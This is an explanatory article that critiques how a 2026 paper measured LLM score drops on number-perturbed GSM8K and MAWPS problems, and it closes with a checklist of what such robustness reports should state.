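A tester also has to know what score the model would have had without the change. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes changed-number problems without hand-written templates. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, turns a problem into a formula. If Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, the total is 48 + 48/2 = 72. The system checks that the formula gives the known answer, chooses new numbers, edits the text and calculates the new answer. With 30 friends and "a fifth as many", the total is 30 + 30/5 = 36.

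The paper, published in June, covers three open models on three benchmarks. The researchers started from problems that GPT-OSS-120B had solved and kept those whose changed versions passed a series of automatic checks. This left 732 of 1,885 problems from GSM8K and 1,597 of 1,700 from MAWPS, a collection of shorter arithmetic problems. They then measured each model's drop from 100%, on the grounds that the originals had all been solved, although only GPT-OSS-120B had solved all of them.

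| Model | Benchmark | All originals | Changed problems | Reported drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | GSM8K | 94.3% | 87.8% | 12.2 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | GSM8K | 83.0% | 80.6% | 19.4 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | GSM8K | 81.4% | 74.2% | 25.8 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | MAWPS | 95.9% | 98.8% | 1.2 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | MAWPS | 88.4% | 96.6% | 3.4 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | MAWPS | 94.5% | 98.3% | 1.8 points |

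On MAWPS, all three models scored higher on the changed problems than on the originals, yet the paper reports a drop for each. The selected problems were probably easier than the full set, so the third-column scores are not the right baseline either.

DeepSeek-R1 solved 1,659 of the 2,000 original GSM8K problems. Even if all of those were among the 1,885 that GPT-OSS-120B solved, DeepSeek-R1 got only 88% of that group right. Its real drop would be about 7 points or less instead of 19, unless the 732 problems that passed the checks were easier for it than the rest. GPT-OSS-120B's starting point of 100% is accurate but overstates its ability, because some of its original successes were probably lucky. Running it again on the same originals would show how many.

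Barker and colleagues conclude that GSM8K scores can overstate how reliably a model does arithmetic. They may be right, but these numbers don't show by how much. They acknowledge that some answers were cut off or hard to read automatically, and that some flawed problems may have passed the checks. Since each model has already answered the original problems, the researchers could count the losses and gains on the 732 problems and run a paired test without running the models again.

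### What a report should state

Someone who reads that a model's score dropped after a change needs the following information to judge the claim:

1. **The exact model and settings.** These include the model version, the date, the full prompt, the reasoning effort and any tools. When Długosz and colleagues repeated the GSM-Symbolic tests, some scores on the originals differed by as much as 22 points, and they could not tell why, partly because the first paper had not named exact versions.
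2. **The number of originals, as well as variants.** "5,000 problems" is misleading if they come from 100 templates.
3. **How the tester chose the originals.** If the model had to solve them first, the report should include its score on a second attempt at the same ones.
4. **Both scores on matching problems, with the losses and gains.** "Lost 9, gained 4" is more informative than "fell 5 points".
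5. **A range of plausible values for the drop.** The calculation should keep all the variants of one template together.
6. **The smallest drop the test could reliably detect.** Without this, a reader can't tell whether "no significant drop" means that the model is stable or that the test is too small.
7. **Other differences between the versions.** For arithmetic, these include the size of the numbers, the number of steps and the length of the text. Results with a calculator, or from people, help to show how much they matter.
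8. **How many variants a person checked, and how many were wrong or ambiguous.** If the tester removed some, scores with and without them are both useful.
9. **Every model and prompt tried.** Eight significant results mean one thing out of eight tests and another out of 100. The report should also say which models are related and whether they all answered the same questions.
10. **Refusals, cut-off replies and unreadable answers**, counted separately from wrong ones.
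11. **The answer to each problem, if the benchmark can be public.** Ivanova and colleagues had only totals to work with and could not run a paired test.
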